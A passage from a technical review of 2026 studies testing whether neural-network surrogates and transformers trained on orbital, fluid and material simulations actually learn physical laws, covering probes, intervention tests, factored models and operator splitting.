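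Vafa and colleagues also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that built up during the rollout until the planet fell into the star or flew away. With tokens, rounding to the nearest bin removes some of the error at every step. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved the problem for continuous coordinates. With a suitable amount of noise, they gave lower errors than tokens for every size of training set. Without noise, they did worse than tokens when the training set was large, as it was in Vafa and colleagues' study.

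Better coordinates and better forecasts did not produce Newton's law, however. That depended on how much of the past the network could see.

### Ellipses from long contexts, forces from short ones

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on orbits around a single star, each recorded at 100 points, and varied how many past positions the models could use for each prediction. They then used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first described the ellipse, and consisted of the lengths of its two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is. The second was the strength and direction of the force.

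| Past positions available | Ellipse, $R^2$ of the probe | Force, $R^2$ of the probe | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the network given 100 positions Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The network given two positions seems to compute the force and use it to predict the next position, so they call it Newtonian.

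A developer who chose between the two models by forecast error would reject the Newtonian network. Its larger error comes from its short context, not from a flaw in its physics. Two positions determine a planet's velocity only roughly if each is slightly wrong, as they always are in a rollout. For a body that moves in a straight line, 100 equally noisy positions give a velocity about 400 times as accurate as two adjacent ones. Astronomers use both a long series of observations and a force law when they fit an orbit that obeys Newton's law to their data. A long context is therefore compatible with a force law, but nothing in the training of these transformers required one.

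With only two positions, by contrast, the network can hardly avoid the force. For short time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}+\mathbf a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf a_i$ is the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. On a circular orbit of radius 1 in their data, the step implied by this formula has an acceleration within 0.3% of the correct one. A network that predicts $\mathbf r_{i+1}$ well from the other two positions has therefore computed the acceleration, or something very close to it. The approximation breaks down where a planet passes close to the star, so the high $R^2$ is not automatic everywhere, but much of it follows from accurate prediction.

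Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass. The acceleration then depends only on the planet's position, so a table of accelerations for one star would give the same probe results as a law that contains the star's mass. Only tests with other stellar masses could distinguish the two.

Vafa and colleagues' data gave even less reason to compute forces. Over a six-month step, a planet like the Earth covers half an orbit and one like Mercury goes round twice. The formula above doesn't work over such a long step, so a network that used forces would have to divide it into many smaller ones. An ellipse gives the later position directly. The simulator also worked this way, calculating the orbits from Kepler's equation instead of adding up forces.

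For a single planet and a single star, the ellipse is an exact consequence of Newton's law, so the Keplerian network describes its data correctly. The two approaches give different predictions when a third body interferes or a rocket fires its engine. Liu and colleagues expect only the force-based network to handle such changes, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

The choice of orbits can also leave the law undetermined. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives an example with two laws, one in which the attraction falls with the square of the distance and one in which it grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. With suitable units, both allow the same circular orbit at the same speed, so data from that orbit alone cannot distinguish them. Releasing the body from other distances would, since at twice the orbit's radius the spring-like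 force is eight times the inverse-square force. The ellipses in the two transformer studies vary enough in size and shape to rule out the spring-like law, so this ambiguity does not explain the missing force law.

### Reading the force without retraining

A direct reply to Vafa and colleagues came from Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the pretrained transformer unchanged and tried to read the force from its tenth layer with a linear probe. These are the results on solar systems outside the range of the training data:

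| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small neural network as the probe | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The linear probe did much better than a weighted sum of the raw positions, so the transformer must have computed something related to the force. The correlation of 0.91 is above the limit of 0.47 for unscaled forces, so it presumably refers to forces within one system or scaled to remove the planet's mass. After full fine-tuning, speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the deep layers, which had changed most. On the real solar system, the forces that the fine-tuned network predicted for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the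 true ones, as if the Sun repelled the planet. The probe on the unchanged network did well on most planets, but its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two methods used different training data. The probe was trained on 10,000 trajectories from the range used in pretraining. The fine-tuning data, which Internò and colleagues copied from the earlier study, contained only stars with the mass of the Sun. They acknowledge this narrowness and think it led the optimiser to discard quantities that were no longer needed. But a linear probe trained on the same narrow data might also have failed. The result for the last layer also suggests that the data contributed to the gap. Fine-tuning only that layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but the correlation still fell to 0.65, so damage to the other layers cannot explain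 that part of the gap.

Their claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is also overstated. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced several candidate formulas, the best of which was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term that the researchers treat as noise. A simpler candidate, $1/(1/r+1.16)$, describes a force that grows with distance. Many formulas are consistent with an average error of 25%.

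Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in pretraining than it did. The pretrained networks forecast a simulated supernova badly, and the linear probe's error in the internal energy was 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced that error to 18%, but the network had learned the task from the new examples, so its success was not evidence of what it had learned in pretraining.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Vafa and colleagues defend fine-tuning because people use foundation models by adapting them to new tasks, and what a network has learned about forces is of little use to them if it disappears during adaptation. Internò and colleagues examine what the network contained before fine-tuning. Their linear probe also involves a small amount of training on the new task, restricted to one set of weights, so the two methods differ in degree. Together, the results suggest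 that this transformer held a rough version of the force that a probe could recover, and that ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples did not make use of it. As tests of transfer to a new task, the probe result counts as a partial success and the fine-tuning result as a failure.

### Readable but unused

A linear probe can also find quantities that play no part in the network's predictions. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested this by changing the quantity inside the network. Suppose a probe reads the energy of a pendulum along a direction $u$ in the network's internal numbers $h$. They replaced the component along $u$ with the one from another pendulum state, $h'$:

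$$h_{\text{new}}=h+u\left(u\cdot h'-u\cdot h\right)$$

They then let the network complete its prediction. If the network used the energy, the prediction should shift in line with the energy of the other state. The probe had predicted the energy with an $R^2$ of 1.00, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. The swap had no more effect than a change in a random direction. For a planet's orbit, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. For the kinetic energy of a fluid in Poseidon, one of the physics foundation models in PhysBiasBench, the figures were 0.92 and 0.06.

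This is good evidence that being able to read a quantity from a network does not show that the network uses it, but it is not evidence against the network's physics. A solver that steps through Newton's equations computes the next position of a pendulum or planet from its present position and velocity, without calculating the energy. The test would therefore find that even a perfect solver has a readable energy that it does not use. Liao and Cao acknowledge that the method can also miss a quantity that the network stores in several places, because the method changes only one direction.

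Linear probes recovered the relevant quantity with an $R^2$ of 1.00 from all twelve networks trained on a separate task with a built-in shortcut, so an audit using only these probes would have passed every network. Yet six of the networks relied on the shortcut and reached an accuracy of only 0.14 outside the training range, while the other six reached 1.00. A measure based on swapping separated the two groups and had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. Because the groups were so far apart, any measure that separated them was almost guaranteed a high correlation, so this result is little evidence of how the measure would perform in less extreme cases.

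Probes also need comparison with untrained networks. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six networks with random weights passed the threshold its researchers had previously used as a sign that a network had learned a conserved quantity. This can happen because a large set of random combinations of the inputs often contains one that resembles the conserved quantity. Internò and colleagues compared their probe with the raw positions, but list no untrained transformer among their orbit baselines. The newer study also changes the conserved quantity during a rollout to test whether errors in it contribute to the forecast error. *LAWFUL* (2026) similarly judges a network by comparing its internal computation with a known physical law, instead of by its accuracy.

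In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated orbits had internal modes whose frequencies scaled with orbit size to the power of −1.4991, very close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. But the frequency of an orbit is already visible in the positions, so a standard frequency analysis of the raw data would find the same relation. The result shows that the network's modes preserve the period of each orbit, but not whether the network computes the force described by Newton's law.

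The force is a better candidate for a swapping test than the energy, because forecasting an orbit step by step requires the force. Liao and Cao did not test it. In the two kinds of transformer that Liu and colleagues trained, replacing the force from one state with the force from another should shift the Newtonian network's next step by a predictable amount and affect the Keplerian network much less. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not fine-tune either network to predict forces, so it is also unknown whether the Newtonian network would pass the test that the original transformer failed.

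## Surrogates tested on changed parameters, materials and combinations of effects

The direct way to test whether a network has learned how gravity depends on a star's mass is to change the mass and check whether the forecast changes correctly. A deliberate change to the physics like this is called an intervention. Neither PhysBiasBench nor Liu and colleagues' orbit data included interventions. Several other 2026 studies did, and most of the successes they report depend on something the designer built into the model.

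### A model that multiplies by the charge

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, built networks of about 9,000 parameters for three simulated systems: charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, charged particles on a two-dimensional grid, and shallow water. They supplied the general form of the equations and left the details to training. A parameter $\theta$, such as charge or gravity, affects the state $z$ through a fixed formula:

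$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\theta\,g(z)+h(z)$$

In this factored model, the network learns the functions $g$ and $h$, and the designer supplies the parameter map, which is multiplication by $\theta$. If $g$ and $h$ are correct for every state that a rollout visits, the model is correct for every value of $\theta$, including values absent from training.

A good fit at one value of $\theta$ does not guarantee that $g$ and $h$ are correct. Suppose that in some state $g=2$ and $h=3$, and all the training data have $\theta=1$. The data determine only the sum, 5. A network with $g=4$ and $h=1$ fits equally well, but at $\theta=2$ it gives $2\cdot4+1=9$ instead of $2\cdot2+3=7$. The designer therefore also has to specify which part of the physics the parameter multiplies. In the water model, gravity multiplies only the potential energy, which depends on the water's height and not on its velocity. This makes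 it possible to separate the effect of gravity from the rest, even though gravity never varies in training.

Wang and colleagues also trained a control that kept most of the structure but took the parameter as an ordinary network input. In the table, an error of 1 is about as bad as always forecasting the mean.

| Intervention | Training value | Test value | Factored model | Control without the map |
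|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the charge, cavity | +1 | −1 | correct in 10 of 10 networks | 1 of 10 |
| Sign of the charge, grid | +1 | −1 | correct in 10 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 |
| Size of the charge, cavity | 1 | 2 | error 0.096 | error 4.2 |
| Gravity, water | 1.0 | 1.5 | error 0.00000000007 | error 1.06 |

In the sign test, an external field makes all the positive particles circle in the same direction, and negative particles should circle the other way. The control in the cavity did worse than chance because it had learned the direction as a fixed feature of the motion. It also got the direction wrong when the charge was doubled, although doubling the charge should not change the direction.

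The factored model's error at the doubled charge was close to that of a model trained directly on that charge, which was 0.088. Over longer rollouts, the cavity's chaotic motion amplified the error, which reached 0.45 by step 1,000. The particles were then in the wrong places, but their speed was off by only 1.9% and the energy by 0.12%. The errors at charges of 1.5 and 2.5 were about the same, so the distance from the training value made little difference.

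Unfamiliar states caused larger errors than unfamiliar parameter values. On the grid, particles with a reversed charge gradually moved into states that the training data did not cover, and the error in their speed grew from 4.6% after 25 steps to 36% after 200. The map extends $g$ and $h$ to a new charge but does not make them accurate in states outside the training data.

### Parameters without a map

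Wang and colleagues predicted that the same models would fail on changes to a parameter that had no map. In the cavity, for example, each particle's charge is spread over a small bell-shaped region. The width of the region appears inside an exponential, so multiplying a learned function by the width would not give the right answer.

A failure could also mean the new case is too hard for a network of this type and size. To check this, they used an oracle control, a model of the same kind that either had the new physics built in or was trained on data from it.

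| Parameter without a map | Change | Error relative to familiar conditions | Oracle control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle width, cavity | 0.10 to 0.16 | 111 times | 1.4 times |
| Exponent of the pressure law, water | 2 to 1.7 | about 7 billion times | error of about 0.000001 |
| Amount of particle smoothing, grid | 3 to 5 | 7 times | 0.34 times |

The oracle controls succeeded, so the networks could represent the new physics once they had the missing information. The grid result is weaker, since Wang and colleagues had set a threshold of 10 times in advance. The figure of 7 billion is so large mostly because the error under familiar conditions was tiny. The water model's absolute error was 0.75, lower than the cavity model's 4.78.

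Wang and colleagues call these failures "refusals", a term that could mislead a user because the model still produces a forecast. That forecast is for the old particle width, and nothing in it indicates that the width has changed.

### Combining effects learned separately

A factored model requires the designer to know which parameter will change. Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting*, rely on a weaker assumption, that the effects in an equation add up:

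$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\mu_1F_1(u)+\mu_2F_2(u)+\dots$$

Each $F$ is one effect, such as diffusion or drift with a current, and its coefficient $\mu$ sets its strength. In training, every trajectory contained only one effect. The test trajectories contained either several effects or one effect with a coefficient outside the training range.

Their method builds on DISCO, a network that reads a short trajectory and generates the weights of a second, smaller network that reproduces the same dynamics. Applying DISCO to the training trajectories gives a library of small networks, called operators. For a new trajectory, the method works as follows:

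1. Use each operator in the library to predict the 16 observed frames one step at a time, and keep the few with the lowest error.
2. Try adding each of the other operators to each of those, and keep the best combinations.
3. Stop when the error no longer falls by at least 5%, or when a combination has five operators.
4. Forecast with the best combination. No weights change at any point.

To combine two operators, the method applies one after the other within each time step, a standard numerical technique called operator splitting. If $f^{\Delta t}$ means running operator $f$ for a time $\Delta t$, the two common versions are

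$$u_{n+1}=f_2^{\Delta t}\!\left(f_1^{\Delta t}(u_n)\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{n+1}=f_1^{\Delta t/2}\!\left(f_2^{\Delta t}\!\left(f_1^{\Delta t/2}(u_n)\right)\right)$$

Halving the time step cuts the one-step splitting error to about a quarter in the first version and an eighth in the second. Splitting also lets the method reach coefficients outside the training range. If the library contains drift speeds only up to 1, the method can produce a speed of 2.5 by applying operators with speeds of 1, 1 and 0.5 in turn.

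The table gives the average relative L2 error over rollouts of 16 to 50 steps. The other models are the Fourier neural operator (FNO), the MPP architecture, Zebra (a transformer that turns frames into tokens) and GEPS (a network that fine-tunes a few of its parameters on the observed frames). All were trained on the same data as DISCO and received the same 16 frames.

| Test | Splitting with search | DISCO alone | Best other model |
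|---|---|---|---|
| Faster drift | 0.052 | 0.768 | 0.492 (FNO) |
| Stronger diffusion | 0.002 | 0.159 | 0.166 (FNO) |
| Stronger nonlinear drift | 0.016 | 0.088 | 0.020 (GEPS) |
| Stronger dispersion | 0.022 | 1.007 | 0.317 (FNO) |
| Drift and diffusion | 0.015 | 0.170 | 0.039 (GEPS) |
| Nonlinear drift and diffusion | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.022 (Zebra) |
| Nonlinear drift and dispersion | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.105 (MPP) |
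| Diffusion and dispersion | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.038 (FNO) |
| Nonlinear drift, diffusion and dispersion | 0.036 | 0.164 | 0.128 (MPP) |
| Chemical reaction and diffusion | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.127 (Zebra) |
| Frictionless flow and viscosity | 0.066 | 0.572 | 0.198 (Zebra) |

Splitting with search performed best in every test except one. Among the combinations, its two lowest errors were for drift with diffusion and diffusion with dispersion. In both pairs, the order of the two effects doesn't affect the result, so splitting them introduces no error. These equations are also linear and probably easier to learn, so exact splitting may not be the only reason for the low errors.

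Serrano and colleagues had also changed how DISCO trains, so that its operators would work from other starting states. For the fluid, they told the network which training trajectories shared the same physics. Without that change, the search had an error of 0.563 on the fluid test, hardly better than DISCO alone.

They also tested the method on a trajectory that included an effect missing from the library. To a mixture of drift (speed 0.5) and diffusion (coefficient 0.3), they added a nonlinear term of increasing strength. At a strength of 0.05 the error barely changed, but at a strength of 1 it reached 0.80, about the same as for DISCO alone. The coefficients of the chosen operators also give estimates of the drift speed and the diffusion coefficient. As the nonlinear term grew stronger, the estimated speed stayed close to 0.5, but the estimated diffusion coefficient fell from 0.32 to 0.05.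 The search had used the diffusion operators to make up for the missing effect, so a user who read the estimated diffusion coefficient as a physical measurement would have been badly wrong.

### Dimensionless transfer between materials

Another way to supply structure is nondimensionalisation, which rewrites a problem in terms of unit-free combinations of its variables so that some parameters disappear. The period $T$ of a pendulum depends on its length $\ell$, on gravity $g$ and on the amplitude of the swing, but the combination $T\sqrt{g/\ell}$ depends only on the amplitude. A network that learns this relationship from one pendulum can forecast the period for any length and gravity, provided the amplitude is within the range it was trained on.

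Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates*, applied the idea to 3D-printed plastic lattices that absorb impacts. The network predicts the force needed to crush a lattice by a given distance. They scaled the force $F$ and the distance $u$ as

$$\hat f=\frac{F}{\sigma_yA}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon=\frac{u}{L}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the stress at which the plastic starts to deform permanently, and $A$ and $L$ are the area and length of the space the lattice occupies. The network also received ten ratios that describe the material, such as its stiffness and density relative to a nylon called PA12.

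Cieślak and Czyżewski trained a network on one material and tested it on another, changing only the scaling and the ten ratios. When they trained it on TPU, a soft and rubbery plastic, and tested it on PA12, the error was 0.32 times the range of forces. When they swapped the materials, the error was 11.3 times the range. They argue that transfer would have been nearly symmetric if nondimensionalisation had removed the differences between materials, and that the network must have learned force curves typical of one material.

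Part of the asymmetry may come from the error measure. Suppose the scaled force curves of two materials have the same shape, but one has a height of 1 and the other a height of 10. A network that always returns the curve it trained on is off by 9 whichever material it trained on. Divided by the height of the true curve, the error is 0.9 if it trained on the lower curve and is tested on the higher one, and 9 if the curves are swapped. A positive force prediction that is too low always has a relative error below 1, but there is no limit to the relative error of one that is too high.

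Networks trained on the target material give a fairer comparison, because they show what error is achievable. Their errors were 0.18 on PA12 and 0.25 on TPU. Transfer from TPU to PA12 therefore made the error about 1.7 times as large, and transfer from PA12 to TPU made it about 45 times as large. The PA12 to TPU result is a failure of transfer, since the network could learn the problem when trained on TPU. The benchmark also counted how many of each network's top ten designs met the safety limits. None did after transfer from PA12 to TPU, but none did for networks trained on TPU either, so this result is no evidence about transfer.

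The failure is less surprising because each network was trained on only one material. Scaling removes the effect of the material's strength, but ten ratios still differ between materials. These ratios were constant in each network's training data, so the network could not learn their effects. This is like training on the pendulum example at one amplitude and testing at another. A stronger test would train on four materials and hold out the fifth, though four examples are still few for learning the effects of ten ratios. All the forces came from a simplified crushing formula, not from experiments.

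### New starting states with the same physics

A model can handle some changes without a parameter map. In the cavity and grid experiments, Wang and colleagues also tested a mixture of charges that had each appeared in training, but never together. On the grid, the factored model predicted the direction of motion correctly in 98% of cases, the control without the map in 90%, and an unstructured network in 47%. The factored model and the control both use the same learned functions to calculate every particle's motion from the field around it, so a new arrangement of particles seen in training consists of local situations also seen in training.

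In *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026) studied a similar kind of transfer with little training data. They kept the equation and its coefficients fixed and changed only the type of starting state. Each network trained on 100 simulations and forecast 100 steps from seven frames. Two of the five networks, me-UNet and KAN-UNet, were U-Nets, which apply small local filters at several resolutions. KAN-UNet uses a different kind of filter from me-UNet, but both treat opposite edges of the square as neighbours, as the simulations do. The other three networks were AFNO and two transformers, ViT and PDE-Transformer.

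The first test used dislocations, line-shaped defects that move and spread through crystals. The training data contained so many overlapping dislocation loops that no single loop was recognisable, while the test states had only a few loops or lines. Most of the networks captured how the loops expand, and the two U-Nets stayed closest to the simulation, but AFNO became unstable.

The second test used the Gray–Scott equations for two reacting chemicals. The networks trained on random patterns and then forecast from lines and blobs. With values scaled between −1 and 1, me-UNet's error was about 0.04 on these new patterns, compared with 0.03 on random ones. KAN-UNet also produced the right kind of pattern. The other three networks' forecasts failed, and ViT's error reached 67 for lines and 206 for blobs.

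That breakdown is weak evidence about generalization, because the same three networks already did poorly on familiar Gray–Scott patterns, where ViT's error was 9. They used the same training settings as the U-Nets, and larger networks may need different settings or more data. ViT also had no information about how the edges connect. The good result for me-UNet is more informative, though its designers built in the local filters and the connected edges. Nguyen and Sandfeld take its success on sparse loops as a strong sign that it learned the dynamics instead of memorising typical patterns. That success is good evidence that the network did not memorise whole images, but local filters could give the same result if small patches of the crowded images resemble patches of the sparse ones. Nguyen and Sandfeld do not claim that the network would work with new coefficients or a new equation.

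### Whose knowledge it is

In the water model, the designers knew how gravity enters the equations, and the network learned how the potential energy depends on the height of the water. The accuracy of the forecast depended on both. In one version of the test, where the true law was nonlinear, Wang and colleagues compared their network with a model that had the same gravity map but assumed a linear law. At a new value of gravity, the linear model's errors were 2 to 17 times as large as the network's.

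An engineer who needs forecasts at a gravity of 1.5 has little reason to care about this division. People supply all the physics in a conventional solver, and nobody considers its forecasts less useful as a result. By the definition of transfer used here, the water model as a whole transfers to new values of gravity.

Where the model's knowledge came from matters when the engineer wants to change something other than charge. If an unstructured network had learned from data how charge affects motion, that would be some reason to expect it had learned other dependences too. The factored model's success with charge gives no such reason, and the model failed when the particle width changed.

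A model's designer can build in the wrong dependence on a parameter, and the usual scores may not show it. Suppose the designer makes a force grow with the square of a parameter when it is really proportional to the parameter. If the parameter equals 1 in all the training and test data, the wrong formula gives the same forecasts as the right one, and so the same errors. At 1.5, it makes the force 50% too strong. Detecting the mistake requires checking the formula against theory or against data with other parameter values.

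Other wrong assumptions do worsen the fit. Wang and colleagues modeled a simple oscillator with a structured model that assumed a nearly quadratic energy, then made the true energy less and less quadratic. The model went from 42 times better than an unstructured network of the same size to 213 times worse.

A designer who can list the terms that might appear in the equations may not need a neural network. When the researchers gave a symbolic regression method a list of candidate terms that included the right ones, it recovered the cavity's equations with coefficient errors of at most 0.07%, better than the network. With 5% noise in the data, the largest coefficient error rose to 94% for the basic method and 10% for a more robust version. Learned components are therefore most useful when the data are noisy or the designer can't list the terms.

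Supplied structure can also make errors predictable. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, considered the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature produced by a pattern of heat sources. The exact solution divides each wave component of the source, with amplitude $f_i$, by a known number $\lambda_i$, which is larger for finer waves. Their model multiplies each component by a learned factor instead. If that factor is wrong by a fraction $\delta_i$, the relative squared error in the gradient of the solution is

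$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{f_i^2/\lambda_i}{\sum_j f_j^2/\lambda_j}$$

This is a weighted average, like an aggregate error over regimes. The model determines the $\delta_i$ and the input determines the weights, so a user can calculate the error for a new source without solving the equation. But the calculation requires the correct factors, $1/\lambda_i$, which are enough to solve the equation exactly. The method explains how errors arise when the answer is known, but would be harder to apply where a surrogate is needed.

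### What a fair intervention test needs

An intervention test is fair only if the model can find out what has changed, either from a parameter in the input or by inferring it from the observed frames. Vafa and colleagues' test of unscaled gravitational forces did not meet this condition, because a model cannot infer a planet's mass from its path. The splitting tests met it, because the 16 frames show how fast a pattern drifts and spreads. The search succeeded on the same frames where DISCO alone failed, so the frames must have contained the necessary information.

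A network cannot learn a parameter's effect from training data in which the parameter never varies, even if it receives the parameter as an input. The unstructured networks in the charge test received the charge as an input, but its value was always +1 in training, so they had no data on what happens at −1. The comparison therefore measures how much the supplied map helps, and provides little evidence about whether networks can learn the effect of charge from suitable data. Training both kinds of model on several charges and testing them on charges outside that range would answer that question.

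A larger network does not solve this problem, since it is trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues trained unstructured networks with 10,000 to 100 million parameters, and none reliably reversed the motion. They call the result inconclusive because only the smallest networks made good enough forecasts at the original charge. They also measured the share of a network's response that changes sign when the charge does. It was 0.99 for the factored model and 0.33 to 0.51 for trained unstructured networks, about the same as for untrained ones.

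The new case must also be learnable in principle, which an oracle control is meant to check. The control needs the same amount of training as the model under test. The first oracle for the particle-width test had half the training and missed its target, which could have made the new physics look unlearnable. An oracle can also reveal a bad measure. Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the doubled-charge test partly by how often the particles circle, but they dropped this criterion after four of the five oracles failed it too. The chaotic motion made the frequency impossible to estimate reliably.

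The result of an intervention test is not meaningful if the model forecasts badly under familiar conditions. One network with 100 million parameters gave the right direction for 76% of the reversed charges but only 53% of the original ones. Its answers therefore depended little on the charge, and the 76% should not be read as partial success.

Finally, the score has to measure something that the change should affect. The direction of circling is a good measure for a reversed charge but a poor one for a doubled charge, which should leave the direction the same. Models without the map passed the doubled-charge test in seven to nine of ten networks by predicting the same motion as before.
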